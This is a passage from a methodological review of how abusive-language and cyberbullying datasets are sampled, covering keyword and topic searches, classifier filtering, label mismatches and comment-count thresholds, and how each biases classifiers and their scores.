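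Training on the new dataset could also lower performance on the old one. After further training on 500 English MLMA tweets, the OLID classifier's average score on OLID fell from 0.795 to 0.435. The size of the drop is uncertain because scores in the three runs ranged from 0.248 to 0.686. Still, the result shows that it can be hard for one classifier to perform well on two datasets, even when they share a platform and a language.

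The study also attributes the further drops of 6.5 points in French and 17.7 points in Arabic to language. This argument has the same gap as the one about platforms. About 69% of the hostile French and Arabic tweets were direct, compared with 11% of the English ones. There were 1,089 English tweets aimed at disability and only one in Arabic. Ousidhoum and colleagues started with roughly equivalent search phrases in the three languages, found that these returned different kinds of tweets, and revised the phrases three times. The French and Arabic scores therefore reflect different collections of tweets as well as different languages.

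### What predicts transfer between languages

In a larger study, *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) examined several possible causes together. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B separately on hate speech datasets in 14 languages and tested each classifier on every language. Where a dataset was large enough, they sampled about 9,000 training posts, half of them hateful. This removed much of the label shift and most of the differences in training set size.

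They then compared the scores of the 182 transfers between languages with three properties of each pair of datasets. They used Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated:

| Property of the pair | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the languages | 0.46 |
| Overlap in collection dates | 0.35 |
| Difference in dataset size | −0.19 |

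Classifiers tended to transfer better between similar languages. One trained on Urdu scored 85 out of 100 on Hindi, and one trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic. But language similarity leaves most of the variation unexplained. The Indonesian classifier scored 79 on Persian, though the two languages are unrelated.

The correlation for language may also partly reflect other causes. The English, French, Spanish and German datasets were one of the groups that transferred well to one another. Bokaei and colleagues took all four from the same earlier project, and all four cover 2016 to 2023, so they might have transferred well partly because of how that project put them together. The correlations are also less certain than the number of pairs suggests, because the 182 pairs come from only 14 datasets and one unusual dataset affects 26 pairs.

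The study provides little evidence about platforms, because most of its data came from Twitter. Sharing a platform did not explain which languages transferred well. Several groups consisted of Twitter datasets, but so did many pairs that transferred badly. The Korean and Chinese datasets formed a group although one came from Twitter and the other from the general web. Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly controlled for topic, platform, labelling scheme and labellers' backgrounds.

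They also read examples of what transferred. Classifiers trained on distant languages often recognised explicit hate, such as a death wish with a racial slur, but usually missed hate that relied on sarcasm or a historical reference. Differences in how explicit the abuse is can therefore affect transfer between languages as well as between platforms.

### Harmless talk about Wikipedia

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko isolated one cause more precisely than these studies did. They suspected that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments learns to associate talk about Wikipedia with harmless comments.

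Their training data were about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, an extension of the dataset that Wulczyn and colleagues built. They ran a topic model on them, which is a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and assigns each text to one of these topics. It found 20 topics. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko read the most typical words in each and sorted the topics into three groups: general conversation, topics linked to insults or identity, and topics specific to Wikipedia, such as editing, copyright and page layout. They then applied the same topics to tweets from the Founta dataset:

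| | General | Insults and identity | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Harmless Wikipedia comments | 24% | 18% | 58% |
| Harmless tweets | 51% | 28% | 21% |

More than half of the harmless Wikipedia comments were about running Wikipedia, while few of the toxic ones were. A mention of an article or a template therefore suggests that a Wikipedia comment is harmless, and using this clue helps a classifier on that platform. Tweets rarely contain such mentions. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier on the Wikipedia-specific topics alone, it flagged a large share of the harmless tweets, apparently because they didn't look like talk about editing.

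They then trained BERT on the full data, on the data without the harmless comments from the Wikipedia topics, and on the data without any comments from those topics. The table gives the share of each kind of tweet that the classifier got right:

| Tweets | All comments | Without harmless Wikipedia topics | Without all Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
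| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Harmless (Founta) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing harmless comments also raises the proportion of toxic ones, which could make a classifier flag more of everything. To test this, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed harmless comments at random, and the classifier caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless tweets. When they removed the Wikipedia topics instead, it caught more abuse and flagged fewer harmless tweets. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, while keeping half of them toxic, didn't change the average results, so size doesn't seem to explain the improvement either.

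Dropping all the Wikipedia-specific topics discarded 54% of the data and left the macro-F1 on Wikipedia's own test set at 0.89. Only the result on racist tweets got slightly worse. A team could therefore save about half the labeling cost by running a topic model before paying for labels.

This is good evidence that topic contributes to poor transfer, but the effect here looks small. The gains are between 1 and 5 points, and the best version still misses 70% of the sexist tweets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also didn't compare it with a classifier trained on the tweets, so we don't know what share of the transfer loss they recovered.

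The topics come from the platform, since Wikipedia editors spend most of their time discussing Wikipedia. The researchers reduced the effect just by choosing different comments from the same platform. A loss in performance can therefore come from a real difference between platforms and still depend on how researchers select the training data.

### Mismatched labels

The differences between rows in that last table are much larger than the gains from removing topics. The same classifier caught 94% of the tweets labelled abusive and 26% of those labelled sexist. Both groups come from Twitter, so the change of platform can't explain the 68-point gap.

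Definitions probably explain part of the difference in results. "Toxic" in the Wikipedia data and "abusive" in the Founta data are both broad labels for rude or hurtful language. Waseem and Hovy's labels cover criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument, the defence of xenophobia or sexism, and support for hashtags such as #BanIslam. A calm, polite tweet can do any of these. If a classifier trained on the Wikipedia data doesn't flag such a tweet, it may be applying the Wikipedia definition correctly, but its answer is still scored as an error.

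Differing definitions explain only part of the 68-point gap. The Wikipedia training data also contain few examples of sexism, and most of the sexist tweets aren't openly obscene. The classifier detected all the sexist tweets that the topic model had placed in its most profane topic.

A single overall score would have hidden all this. The classifier's macro-F1 on the combined tweets was about 0.90, because 72% of the tweets it was supposed to flag came from the Founta "abusive" class, where it did well.

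Other datasets have similar mismatches. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared the definitions and texts of six English datasets: four from Twitter, one from Facebook and one from Wikipedia. Some definitions listed specific criteria, as Waseem and Hovy's does. The Facebook dataset defined covert aggression as aggression that isn't overt, which gives labellers little help. In the Wikipedia dataset, "insult" was supposed to be a type of toxicity, but 301 comments were labelled "insult" and not "toxic".

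Fortuna and colleagues then turned each text into a list of numbers representing its vocabulary, averaged the numbers for each label, and measured how close the averages were. Labels with similar names were sometimes far apart. "Toxicity" on Wikipedia was not close to "aggression" on Facebook, although both are meant as general terms for abuse. The sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data were closer to toxic Wikipedia comments than to the misogynous tweets in another Twitter dataset. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most of the public datasets were incompatible.

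Their method can't show that definitions alone are responsible, because the texts it compares under each label also depend on the selection rule. If two teams used the same definition but one searched for tweets about sport and the other for tweets about politics, their average texts would also be far apart.

A second experiment has a similar weakness. Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective on the six datasets and found a higher F1 for hate speech on the Davidson tweets than on the Wikipedia comments. They took this as a sign that each dataset has its own kind of hate speech. But harmless posts make up only 17% of the Davidson data and about 90% of the Wikipedia data, so F1 would probably be lower on the Wikipedia comments even if the definitions matched.

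Labels have not become much more consistent since then. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found inconsistent definitions of hate speech and many different label sets in English datasets. Researchers usually handle this by merging all the labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". The datasets then look compatible, but a post that is harmless under one definition and abusive under another still has conflicting labels.

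### A design that would separate the causes

To separate the effect of the platform from that of the selection rule, a team could collect data from two platforms, using the same two rules on each, such as a random sample and a keyword search. The team would collect all four datasets in the same weeks, write one annotation guide, and mix the posts before dividing them among the same labellers, who should see the same amount of context for each post. The four training sets should also be the same size and have the same share of abuse, so that neither affects the comparison.

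The team would then train a classifier on each dataset and test all four on the same random sample from platform B. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Training data | Macro-F1 on B's random sample |
|---|---|
| B, random sample | 0.70 |
| A, random sample | 0.64 |
| B, keyword search | 0.55 |
| A, keyword search | 0.50 |

In this example, changing only the platform lowers performance by 6 points, and changing only the selection rule lowers it by 15. Changing both lowers it by 20, which is close to the sum of the two, so the causes act almost independently. An ordinary study would have only the first and last rows, and might attribute the whole 20-point drop to the change of platform.

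The design is expensive because of the random samples. By the earlier estimate, finding 1,000 attacks in a random sample would cost about $40,000, so two such samples would cost about $80,000. A team could save money by comparing two kinds of enriched sample instead, but it would then learn only about those two sampling rules. It would also have to decide what counts as the same rule on both platforms, since the same keywords can bring back different kinds of post on each. The result would apply to only one pair of platforms, so other teams would need to repeat the study on more pairs.

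Existing datasets cover parts of this design. Wulczyn and colleagues' two Wikipedia samples were selected by different rules and labelled the same way. The Italian competition used one set of labels for two platforms, but it had only one dataset from each, so the effect of the platform can't be separated from that of any difference in collection. One of the Arabic datasets in the *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* comes closer to the platform half of the design, with 4,000 comments from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube labelled under one scheme. A second set from each of the three platforms, collected by a different rule and labelled under the same scheme, would complete the design.

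## Collecting posts by keyword

Researchers most often choose posts for labelling by searching for keywords. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Of these, 73 were compiled by searching for keywords or hashtags, 26 by collecting replies to particular pages or accounts, and 25 by collecting posts by particular users. Some datasets combined several methods.

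Searching for posts by keyword takes little effort and raises the share of abuse among the posts collected. But it also determines which kinds of abuse a classifier's training and test sets can contain.

### Five ways to find more abuse

Keyword selection in the strict sense means keeping posts that contain a word from a list of slurs or swear words. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, used the list from Hatebase, a website that collects terms its users consider hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms, found 33,458 users and downloaded their timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. They then drew about 25,000 tweets at random from those that contained a listed term. Crowd workers labelled 5% of this sample as hate speech and 76% as offensive but not hateful.

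Topic or hashtag search uses words that need not be abusive but tend to attract abuse. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, began with a manual search for slurs and terms about minorities, and noted other terms that came up in the hateful tweets. They then ran 17 queries, which included a few slurs but also "immigrant", "gamergate", "victim card" and "MKR" (the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets). They retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914, of which 32% were racist or sexist.

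Boosted random sampling adds a smaller enriched sample to a random one. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, collected 32 million tweets over 11 days from a public stream of 1% of Twitter's traffic. Of the 80,000 they selected for labelling, 87.5% were random, apart from basic filters for spam and language, and 12.5% were chosen for having strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word.

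A team can also sample comments from blocked users, as Wulczyn and colleagues did on Wikipedia. They added these comments to a random sample, so their whole dataset is a boosted random sample too. Blocked users are people whose attacks moderators noticed, and they may attack differently from everyone else. Wulczyn and colleagues found that most attacks on Wikipedia did not come from a few malicious users.

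The last method is to run an existing classifier and label only the posts it flags. Wang and colleagues found seven datasets that used another model's scores this way. Ziems and colleagues used the classifier that Davidson and colleagues had trained.

### Abuse without a listed word

A keyword search for abusive terms misses harassment written in ordinary words, such as classmates commenting "nobody asked" under every photo. It also misses slurs that people misspell on purpose, a criticism that Vidgen and Derczynski repeat in their review.

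Davidson and colleagues saw the consequences in their own classifier, which had an overall F1 of 0.90 but found only 61% of the hate speech. Most of the hateful tweets it misclassified as harmless contained no slurs or swear words. One said that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States. The researchers called for training data that includes hate speech without particular keywords. They also advised anyone who must use a keyword list to choose a short, precise one. Such a list would waste fewer labels on harmless posts but leave out even more of the abuse.

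The test set has the same gap as the training set, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. Let *c* be the share of a platform's abusive posts that contain a listed word. Let *R1* be the classifier's recall on those posts, and *R0* its recall on abusive posts without a listed word. Every abusive post belongs to one group or the other, so recall in the population is the average of the two, weighted by their sizes:

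population recall = *c* × *R1* + (1 − *c*) × *R0*

Suppose *c* is 0.4, *R1* is 0.9 and *R0* is 0.3. Among 1,000 abusive posts, the counts are:

| | Abusive posts | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Without a listed word | 600 | 180 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 0.54 |

A test set collected with the same list contains only posts from the first row, so it gives a recall of 0.9. This overstates population recall by (1 − *c*) × (*R1* − *R0*), here 0.36. Labelling more posts from the same search would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise but would not move it closer to the population recall of 0.54. A team that knew *c* and *R1* but not *R0* could conclude only that population recall lies between 0.36 and 0.96.

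Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, give some idea of how much *c* varies. They searched three sets of tweets for 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words from another list. The sets were Davidson's, Founta's and AbuseEval, a version of OLID in which experts marked which tweets were abusive. They kept abuse, including hate speech, separate from language that is merely offensive.

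| Dataset | Abusive tweets | With a listed word | *c* | Harmless tweets with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 2,927 | 764 | 0.26 | 6% |
| Founta | 4,965 | 2,673 | 0.54 | 8% |
| Davidson | 1,430 | 1,408 | 0.98 | 96% |

With *R1* at 0.9 and *R0* at 0.3, these values of *c* would give recalls of 0.46, 0.62 and 0.89. None of them is the true value of *c* for Twitter. Davidson and colleagues selected tweets with one of the same lists, and Founta and colleagues boosted their sample with both, which raises *c*. AbuseEval is probably the best guide, since its tweets came from searches for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control", but those searches introduce their own bias.

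The Founta figure is also hard to explain. Yin and Zubiaga used a version with about 100,000 tweets, 32% of them offensive or hateful. If boosted tweets made up 12.5% of the dataset and all of them were abusive, 22% of the random tweets would also have to be abusive to reach that share. Founta and colleagues put the rate on Twitter at 0.1% to 3%. The larger version may contain more boosted tweets than the published design specifies, or its labels may be much broader than the definition of abuse used for that estimate.

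Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT on each dataset. All three classifiers tended to classify any post without a listed word as harmless. They missed abusive posts this way more often than they flagged harmless posts for containing a swear word. The Davidson data had only 22 abusive tweets without a listed word, far too few to learn from.

But the keyword search also had a benefit. Nearly all of Davidson's harmless tweets contain a listed word, so the classifier trained on them wrongly flagged harmless tweets with listed words much less often than the other two did. Waseem and Hovy had defended their own search on similar grounds, since it brought in harmless tweets with the same words as the racist ones, such as a tweet arguing that banning Muslims solves nothing. Yin and Zubiaga therefore think that searching for slurs can help when the target is a community that often uses reclaimed slurs,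 as long as the training data also contain enough abuse without slurs.

Listed words can be common in a dataset without being strongly associated with abusive labels. Yin and Zubiaga found the association strongest in the Founta data and weakest in Davidson's, and the order stays the same if their chi-squared statistic is divided by the size of each dataset. They attribute the weak association in Davidson's data to the labellers' instructions, which explained that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Another, simpler reason is that if 99% of the tweets contain a listed word, its presence can't do much to distinguish abusive tweets from the rest.

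### Harmless posts and shortcut words

Keyword sampling collects an unusual set of harmless posts. Some of the harmless posts in Davidson's dataset were included because Hatebase lists "charlie" and "bird". Hatebase also lists "India", which *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out is harmless in the overwhelming majority of uses. A classifier's training data then includes few of the ordinary posts that make up most of a platform.

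Topic searches create a different problem, as Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) showed in *Detection of Abusive Language*. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs in abusive posts than it would by chance. The top ten words in the Founta data were all insults, slurs and swear words, but the top four in the Waseem and Hovy data were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets were about women commentating on football. Both datasets come from Twitter, so the difference can't be due to the platform.

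A classifier can use these words as shortcuts that predict the label in one dataset but have little to do with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained fastText on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% of all 500 to be abusive. So at most 25 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were abusive, a precision of about 7% at most.

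They also measured how much the shortcuts helped on the original test. Removing 25 topic words lowered macro-F1 from 0.805 to 0.747, and removing only the 17 query words lowered it to 0.763. These moderate losses only roughly measure the shortcuts' effect. The researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words, so others remained. Some of the query words are slurs, which are legitimate evidence of abuse, so part of the second loss would occur in an unbiased dataset too.

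Wiegand and colleagues then compared six datasets, using the same type of classifier for each. The datasets were the Founta tweets, the Waseem and Hovy tweets, an extended version of the Wikipedia data, and three datasets known as Razavi, Warner and Kumar. They called abuse explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words, and implicit otherwise.

| Dataset | Selection | Explicit share of abuse | Macro-F1 |
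|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Boosted random | 77% | 0.882 |
| Founta | Boosted random | 76% | 0.873 |
| Razavi | Boosted random | 65% | 0.833 |
| Warner | By topic | 51% | 0.718 |
| Waseem and Hovy | By topic | 44% | 0.805 |
| Kumar | By topic | 33% | 0.704 |

Scores fall as abuse becomes less explicit, which makes sense because swear words are easy for a classifier to learn. The exception is the Waseem and Hovy data, where the classifier does well even though more than half of the abuse is implicit. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to the shortcuts.

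Classifiers trained on Founta or Wikipedia data scored only 0.648 and 0.603, respectively, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. The average transfer loss was about 9 points among the three boosted random datasets and about 16 among the three topic datasets. Some of the 16-point loss arises because a classifier trained on the target dataset can use shortcuts that a classifier trained elsewhere has not learned.

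These results differ from the Davidson data, where a word search produced almost entirely explicit abuse, probably because the searches used different kinds of words. A search for slurs returns posts with slurs, while a search for a cooking show or a political dispute can return hostility in plain language. Readers can therefore infer little about the likely bias from the term "keyword sampling" in a paper's methods section unless the paper also lists the keywords.

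### Both methods on the same collection

The six datasets differ in platform and labels as well as in how their posts were selected. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed the differences in platform and labels by applying both selection methods to each of two collections, the extended Wikipedia dataset and 1.8 million posts from the commenting platform Civil Comments.

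They drew three random samples of 20,000 comments from each collection. They treated these as boosted random samples because the Wikipedia collection contained extra comments from blocked users and Civil Comments had probably been boosted too. They then drew three samples of the same size from comments with a topic word such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism", and for Civil Comments they also tried a single topic word, "Trump". They trained and tested an SVM within each sample, and used a short, hand-checked lexicon to identify explicit abuse.

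| Collection | Selection | Share abusive | Explicit share of abuse | F1 for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 64% | 0.656 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 65% | 0.520 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 32% | 0.337 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 39% | 0.289 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 39% | 0.389 |

Razo and Kübler agree with Wiegand and colleagues that abuse is harder to detect in samples chosen with a broad set of topic words. The lower share of abuse may explain some of this difference in the Wikipedia data, but it can't explain it in Civil Comments, where the topic samples contained more abuse than the random ones.

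The two studies differ on why topic samples are harder. Wiegand and colleagues found more implicit abuse in them, but Razo and Kübler found about the same amount in Wikipedia and less in Civil Comments. The word-list measure of implicit abuse is also shaky. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, 91% of the abusive comments and 77% of the harmless ones contained an "abusive" word from the much longer lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues had used. Three native speakers who checked the shorter list behind that lexicon rejected about half of its 551 words, including "gossip" and "aloof".

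The papers also disagree about the size of the effect. Razo and Kübler describe the difference between the methods as about 1%, compared with up to 18 points among the six datasets. But their F1 scores for abuse differ by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. In macro-F1, which Wiegand and colleagues used, the gaps are about 7 and 3 points. The 1% figure matches only the accuracy scores on Civil Comments, and accuracy hardly changes when abuse is rare.

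Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method. The F1 for abuse differs by 32 points between the two random samples, more than twice the largest effect of sampling. But the two collections differ in labels as well as platform, so "source" includes both. The comparison may also understate the effect of sampling, because the topic samples came from already enriched collections. Searching a whole platform could change the mix of posts much more.

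They trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample and left testing on the other kind for later. Their results therefore show how hard each kind of sample is for a classifier trained on that kind, but not how much worse a classifier trained on topic samples would do on random posts.

### Filtering with an existing classifier

A classifier can replace the word list, but if it learned from a keyword dataset, the list still has an influence. Ziems and colleagues' Twitter dataset is a good example because they reported how many tweets remained after each step:

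| Step | Tweets remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from Twitter | 1.3 million |
| Original English tweets that mention another account | 280,301 |
| Flagged as hateful or offensive by Davidson's classifier | 9,803 |
| Still available when labelling began | 6,897 |
| Labelled, with a complete thread and an identifiable target | 5,537 |

By the lower of the paper's two figures, 0.7% of the labelled tweets, or about 39, were cyberbullying.

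The filter removed 96.5% of the tweets that reached it. Ziems and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.90 for it, but that score comes from Davidson's dataset, in which nearly all tweets contain a listed word. The filter's recall could be much lower on ordinary tweets that mention another account, especially for attacks without slurs.

That recall can't be calculated from the dataset because nobody labelled any of the 270,498 rejected tweets. If 74.8% of all the tweets the classifier flagged were aggressive, the same share as in the labelled tweets, it caught about 7,300 aggressive tweets. Its recall would then be 73% if 1% of the rejected tweets were also aggressive, and 35% if 5% were. Labelling a random sample of 1,000 rejected tweets would have shown which estimate was closer.

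The other steps also affect which bullying remains. The second step drops tweets that insult a classmate without tagging them. Nearly 30% of the flagged tweets had become unavailable before labelling, and these may have included some of the worst. Requiring an identifiable target is reasonable for a study of power imbalances, but it removes attacks on people who aren't on Twitter.

*A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians (2019)* used a similar filter, but tweets that the filter missed could still enter the sample. For one part of the study, the researchers drew 500 tweets from those that existing tools had marked as abusive or negative, and 500 from the rest. They recorded how much more likely a tweet in the first group was to be drawn, and used this to weight the results to represent Twitter.

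Using several classifiers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In pooling, a method from research on search engines, several classifiers rank the posts and people label those near the top of each ranking. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) acknowledges that if the classifiers learned from datasets with a narrow range of topics, the new dataset can inherit that bias.

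These selection rules also make it hard to compare how common bullying is across datasets. Ziems and colleagues list the share of positive labels in seven earlier ones:

| Platform | Size | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,954 | 29.0% |
| Formspring | 13,160 | 19.4% |
| Formspring | 3,915 | 14.2% |
| Mixed | 3,279 | 12.0% |
| Twitter | 10,007 | 6.0% |
| Ask.fm | 113,698 | 4.7% |
| Twitter | 4,865 | 1.9% |

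The Instagram items are whole sessions, which the researchers partly selected for profanity, and the definitions of bullying vary from row to row, so we can't conclude that bullying is fifteen times as common on Instagram as on Twitter. Even on Twitter, the shares range from 0.7% in Ziems and colleagues' own data to 6.0%. Their share is the lowest despite a filter that should have raised it, perhaps because their labellers read the whole thread and could recognise a joke. In most of the earlier studies, labellers saw single messages.

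### Is it safe to select on the text alone?

There is a good theoretical argument that keyword selection need not bias a classifier. The search and the classifier both use only the text, so the search changes which texts appear in the data but shouldn't change whether a given text is abusive.

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, states the conditions for this. Let *s* = 1 mean that a post enters the sample. If selection depends only on the text, then P(*s*=1|*x*,*y*) = P(*s*=1|*x*), and by Bayes' rule:

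P(*y*|*x*,*s*=1) = P(*s*=1|*x*,*y*) × P(*y*|*x*) / P(*s*=1|*x*) = P(*y*|*x*)

Selection then causes only covariate shift. With enough data, a method that estimates P(*y*|*x*) directly, such as logistic regression, should produce the same estimates as it would from a random sample.

Zadrozny tested this on a standard dataset about people, making those under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set. As the training set grew, the disadvantage of the biased sample shrank for logistic regression but not for a common type of SVM. Naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence, made more errors as the biased training set grew. So a biased sample can still hurt some classifiers even when the conditions hold.

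The argument assumes that *x* includes everything that affects selection and that every possible *x* has some chance of entering the sample. In Zadrozny's experiment, older people were less likely to be sampled, but some were. In a pure keyword search, a post without a listed word has an inclusion probability of zero. The formula then divides by zero, and the sample contains no information about P(*y*|*x*) for that post. The classifier can only extrapolate from posts that contain listed words, and collecting more of them doesn't provide that information.

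A classifier can go wrong on tweets about football even if every tweet in its training data is labelled correctly. "Football" was not among Waseem and Hovy's queries, so a tweet about football generally got into the data only if it also matched one of them. As a result, the share of abuse was far higher among the football tweets in the sample than among football tweets in general. A classifier rarely sees the same tweet twice, so it has to generalise from individual words, and this one applied what it had learned from the sample to all football tweets.

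Boosted random sampling satisfies the second premise, because any post can enter through the random part. But the random part may contain few attacks. Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample contained only about 340, and attacks of any particular kind would be much rarer. Weighting the rare examples more heavily corrects the average but makes the result depend on a few posts. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the resulting errors can become excessively large when selection bias is strong.

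The first premise often fails too, because selection may depend on things the text doesn't show. Davidson and colleagues took tweets only from people who had already used a listed term. If those people swear at their friends more than others do, the same words are more likely to be a joke in the sample than elsewhere. Sampling from users whom moderators blocked for attacking people tends to have the opposite effect.

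Deletion breaks the premise more directly, because whether a post is deleted can depend on whether it is abusive. Suppose half of a phrase's uses are abusive, and half of the abusive uses and a tenth of the harmless ones are deleted before anyone labels them. Of every 100 uses, 25 abusive and 45 harmless ones remain, so P(*y*|*x*), the probability that a use of the phrase is abusive, falls from 50% to about 36% even though the text is the same.

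A team can fill the gap in coverage by labelling a random sample of posts that contain no listed words, which would also let it measure *R0*. If 1% of a platform's posts are abusive and *c* is 0.4, about six posts in 1,000 are abusive and contain no listed word. Finding 100 of them in a random sample would take roughly 16,700 labelled posts, or about $6,000 at the 36 cents per item that Ziems and colleagues paid.

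## Requiring a minimum number of comments

Researchers who label whole sessions often filter them by activity as well as by wording. An engagement threshold keeps a session only if it has enough activity, such as 15 comments. They can also apply a threshold to users, for instance by dropping accounts that rarely post.

People whose posts attract many comments differ from people whose posts attract few, and they may be bullied in different ways. Requiring a minimum number of comments may therefore skew a sample, even though it seems more neutral than a list of swear words because it ignores what anyone wrote.

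### The argument for a threshold

The usual argument runs like this:

1. Cyberbullying requires repeated aggression.
2. Repetition is visible only in a session with many comments.
3. So labellers can't tell whether a short session is cyberbullying.
4. So a cyberbullying dataset should leave short sessions out.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues required at least 15 comments on Instagram because they wanted labellers to see enough comments to judge how often the negativity recurred.

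Some psychologists reject the first premise, and researchers who accept it don't always take repetition to mean many messages. Hosseinmardi and colleagues themselves count sharing a negative photo with several people as repetition. In *Scalable and Timely Detection of Cyberbullying in Online Social Networks*, a thesis from the same research group, Rafiq (2018) agrees that uploading one embarrassing picture can be enough. If people then ridicule the picture in other chats, the original post may have no comments.

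Rafiq also lists eight types of cyberbullying from earlier research. One is exclusion, deliberately keeping someone out of an online group, which leaves no comments to count toward a threshold. Another is outing, or revealing someone's private information, which can take a single message.

The second premise is weaker still, because repetition requires only two acts. *Mean Birds* (Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2017), a study of Twitter, defines a bully as someone who posts at least two negative tweets on the same topic, intending to harm people who may not be able to defend themselves easily. A thread with only two comments could show repetition in this sense.

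Repetition can also be spread over several posts. If six classmates write "nobody asked" under each of the 20 photos a girl posts in a month, and nobody else comments, she receives 120 hostile comments. A 15-comment minimum removes all 20 sessions, because each has only six. Labellers who saw the sessions together would spot the pattern.

Nor does a long thread necessarily contain repetition. A minimum counts every comment, so a post with 14 compliments and one insult passes.

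Even if labellers can't judge a short session, step 4 doesn't follow, because a team could let them answer "can't tell" or show them the account's other posts. A study of long public threads can reasonably leave out short sessions, but its results then apply only to such threads. Lowering the minimum on public posts would still not reveal bullying in direct messages and closed group chats.

### Two Instagram studies with the same minimum

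Hosseinmardi and colleagues' detection study has a companion from the same year. In it, Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network*, tried to forecast bullying as well as detect it. Both studies drew on 25,000 public Instagram accounts and asked five crowd workers about each session. Both required at least 15 comments. They differed mainly in how much bad language a session needed:

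| | Detection study | Prediction study |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum comments | 15 | 15 |
| Reason for choosing 15 | A quarter of the average number of comments, 59.6 | Close to an average ratio of about 16 between two kinds of comment |
| Language rule | Negative words in over 40% of comments by people other than the owner | At least one profane word |
| Sessions labelled | 998 | 2,218 |
| Judged bullying by a majority | About 52% | About 30% |

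The two reasons for choosing 15 are unrelated, and neither shows that labellers need 15 comments. The detection study doesn't explain why a quarter of the average is the right minimum. The ratio in the prediction study compares the number of comments by people who aren't the owner's friends with the number by the owner. A thread of 17 comments and one of 1,700 could both have a ratio of 16, so the ratio is little help in deciding how many comments are needed to make repetition visible.

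The papers also disagree about the size of the collection. The detection study reports 697,000 sessions. The prediction study reports 3,165,000, of which 697,000 contained a profane word in a comment by someone other than the owner. If the prediction study is right, the detection study may have started with sessions already filtered for profanity, and the average of 59.6 comments may describe only those sessions.

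The 52% and 30% figures both exclude short threads and threads without bad language, so neither is the prevalence of bullying on Instagram. According to the prediction study, only 22% of the collected sessions contained profanity from other users.

The difference between 52% and 30% probably reflects the stricter language rule, but more swearing did not always mean more bullying. In the prediction study, the share of sessions judged to be bullying rose until about 60% of the comments were negative and then fell. Hosseinmardi and colleagues read the most negative threads and found that people were typically arguing about sport or politics, discussing tattoos, or swearing at friends.

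For the forecasting part of the study, they also labelled sessions without any profanity, again requiring a minimum number of comments. They kept 1,142 of these and added them to 1,954 of the profane ones. Labellers saw bullying in 18% of the combined set, compared with 29% of the profane sessions alone. These rounded percentages imply that labellers saw bullying in fewer than 20 of the 1,142 sessions without profanity.

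This could mean that bullying without swear words is rare in long Instagram threads, or that labellers seldom recognise it. Yi and Zubiaga warn that untrained crowd workers may rely on offensive words to decide what counts as cyberbullying.

### Whose sessions the Instagram rules kept

The 15-comment minimum was one of several rules that favoured popular accounts. The researchers found accounts by snowball sampling, starting from one account and following its connections to others. This method tends to reach well-connected people. It produced about 41,000 accounts, but 39% were private, and the researchers could use only the public ones.

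In the detection study, the accounts that passed the filters generally had more followers than those in the full collection. Many belonged to singers, other celebrities, tattoo artists or people well known locally. In the prediction study, the accounts behind the labelled sessions had over 400,000 followers on average. A few very famous people can raise such an average a lot, but these accounts are still very different from that of a teenager whose only commenters are classmates.

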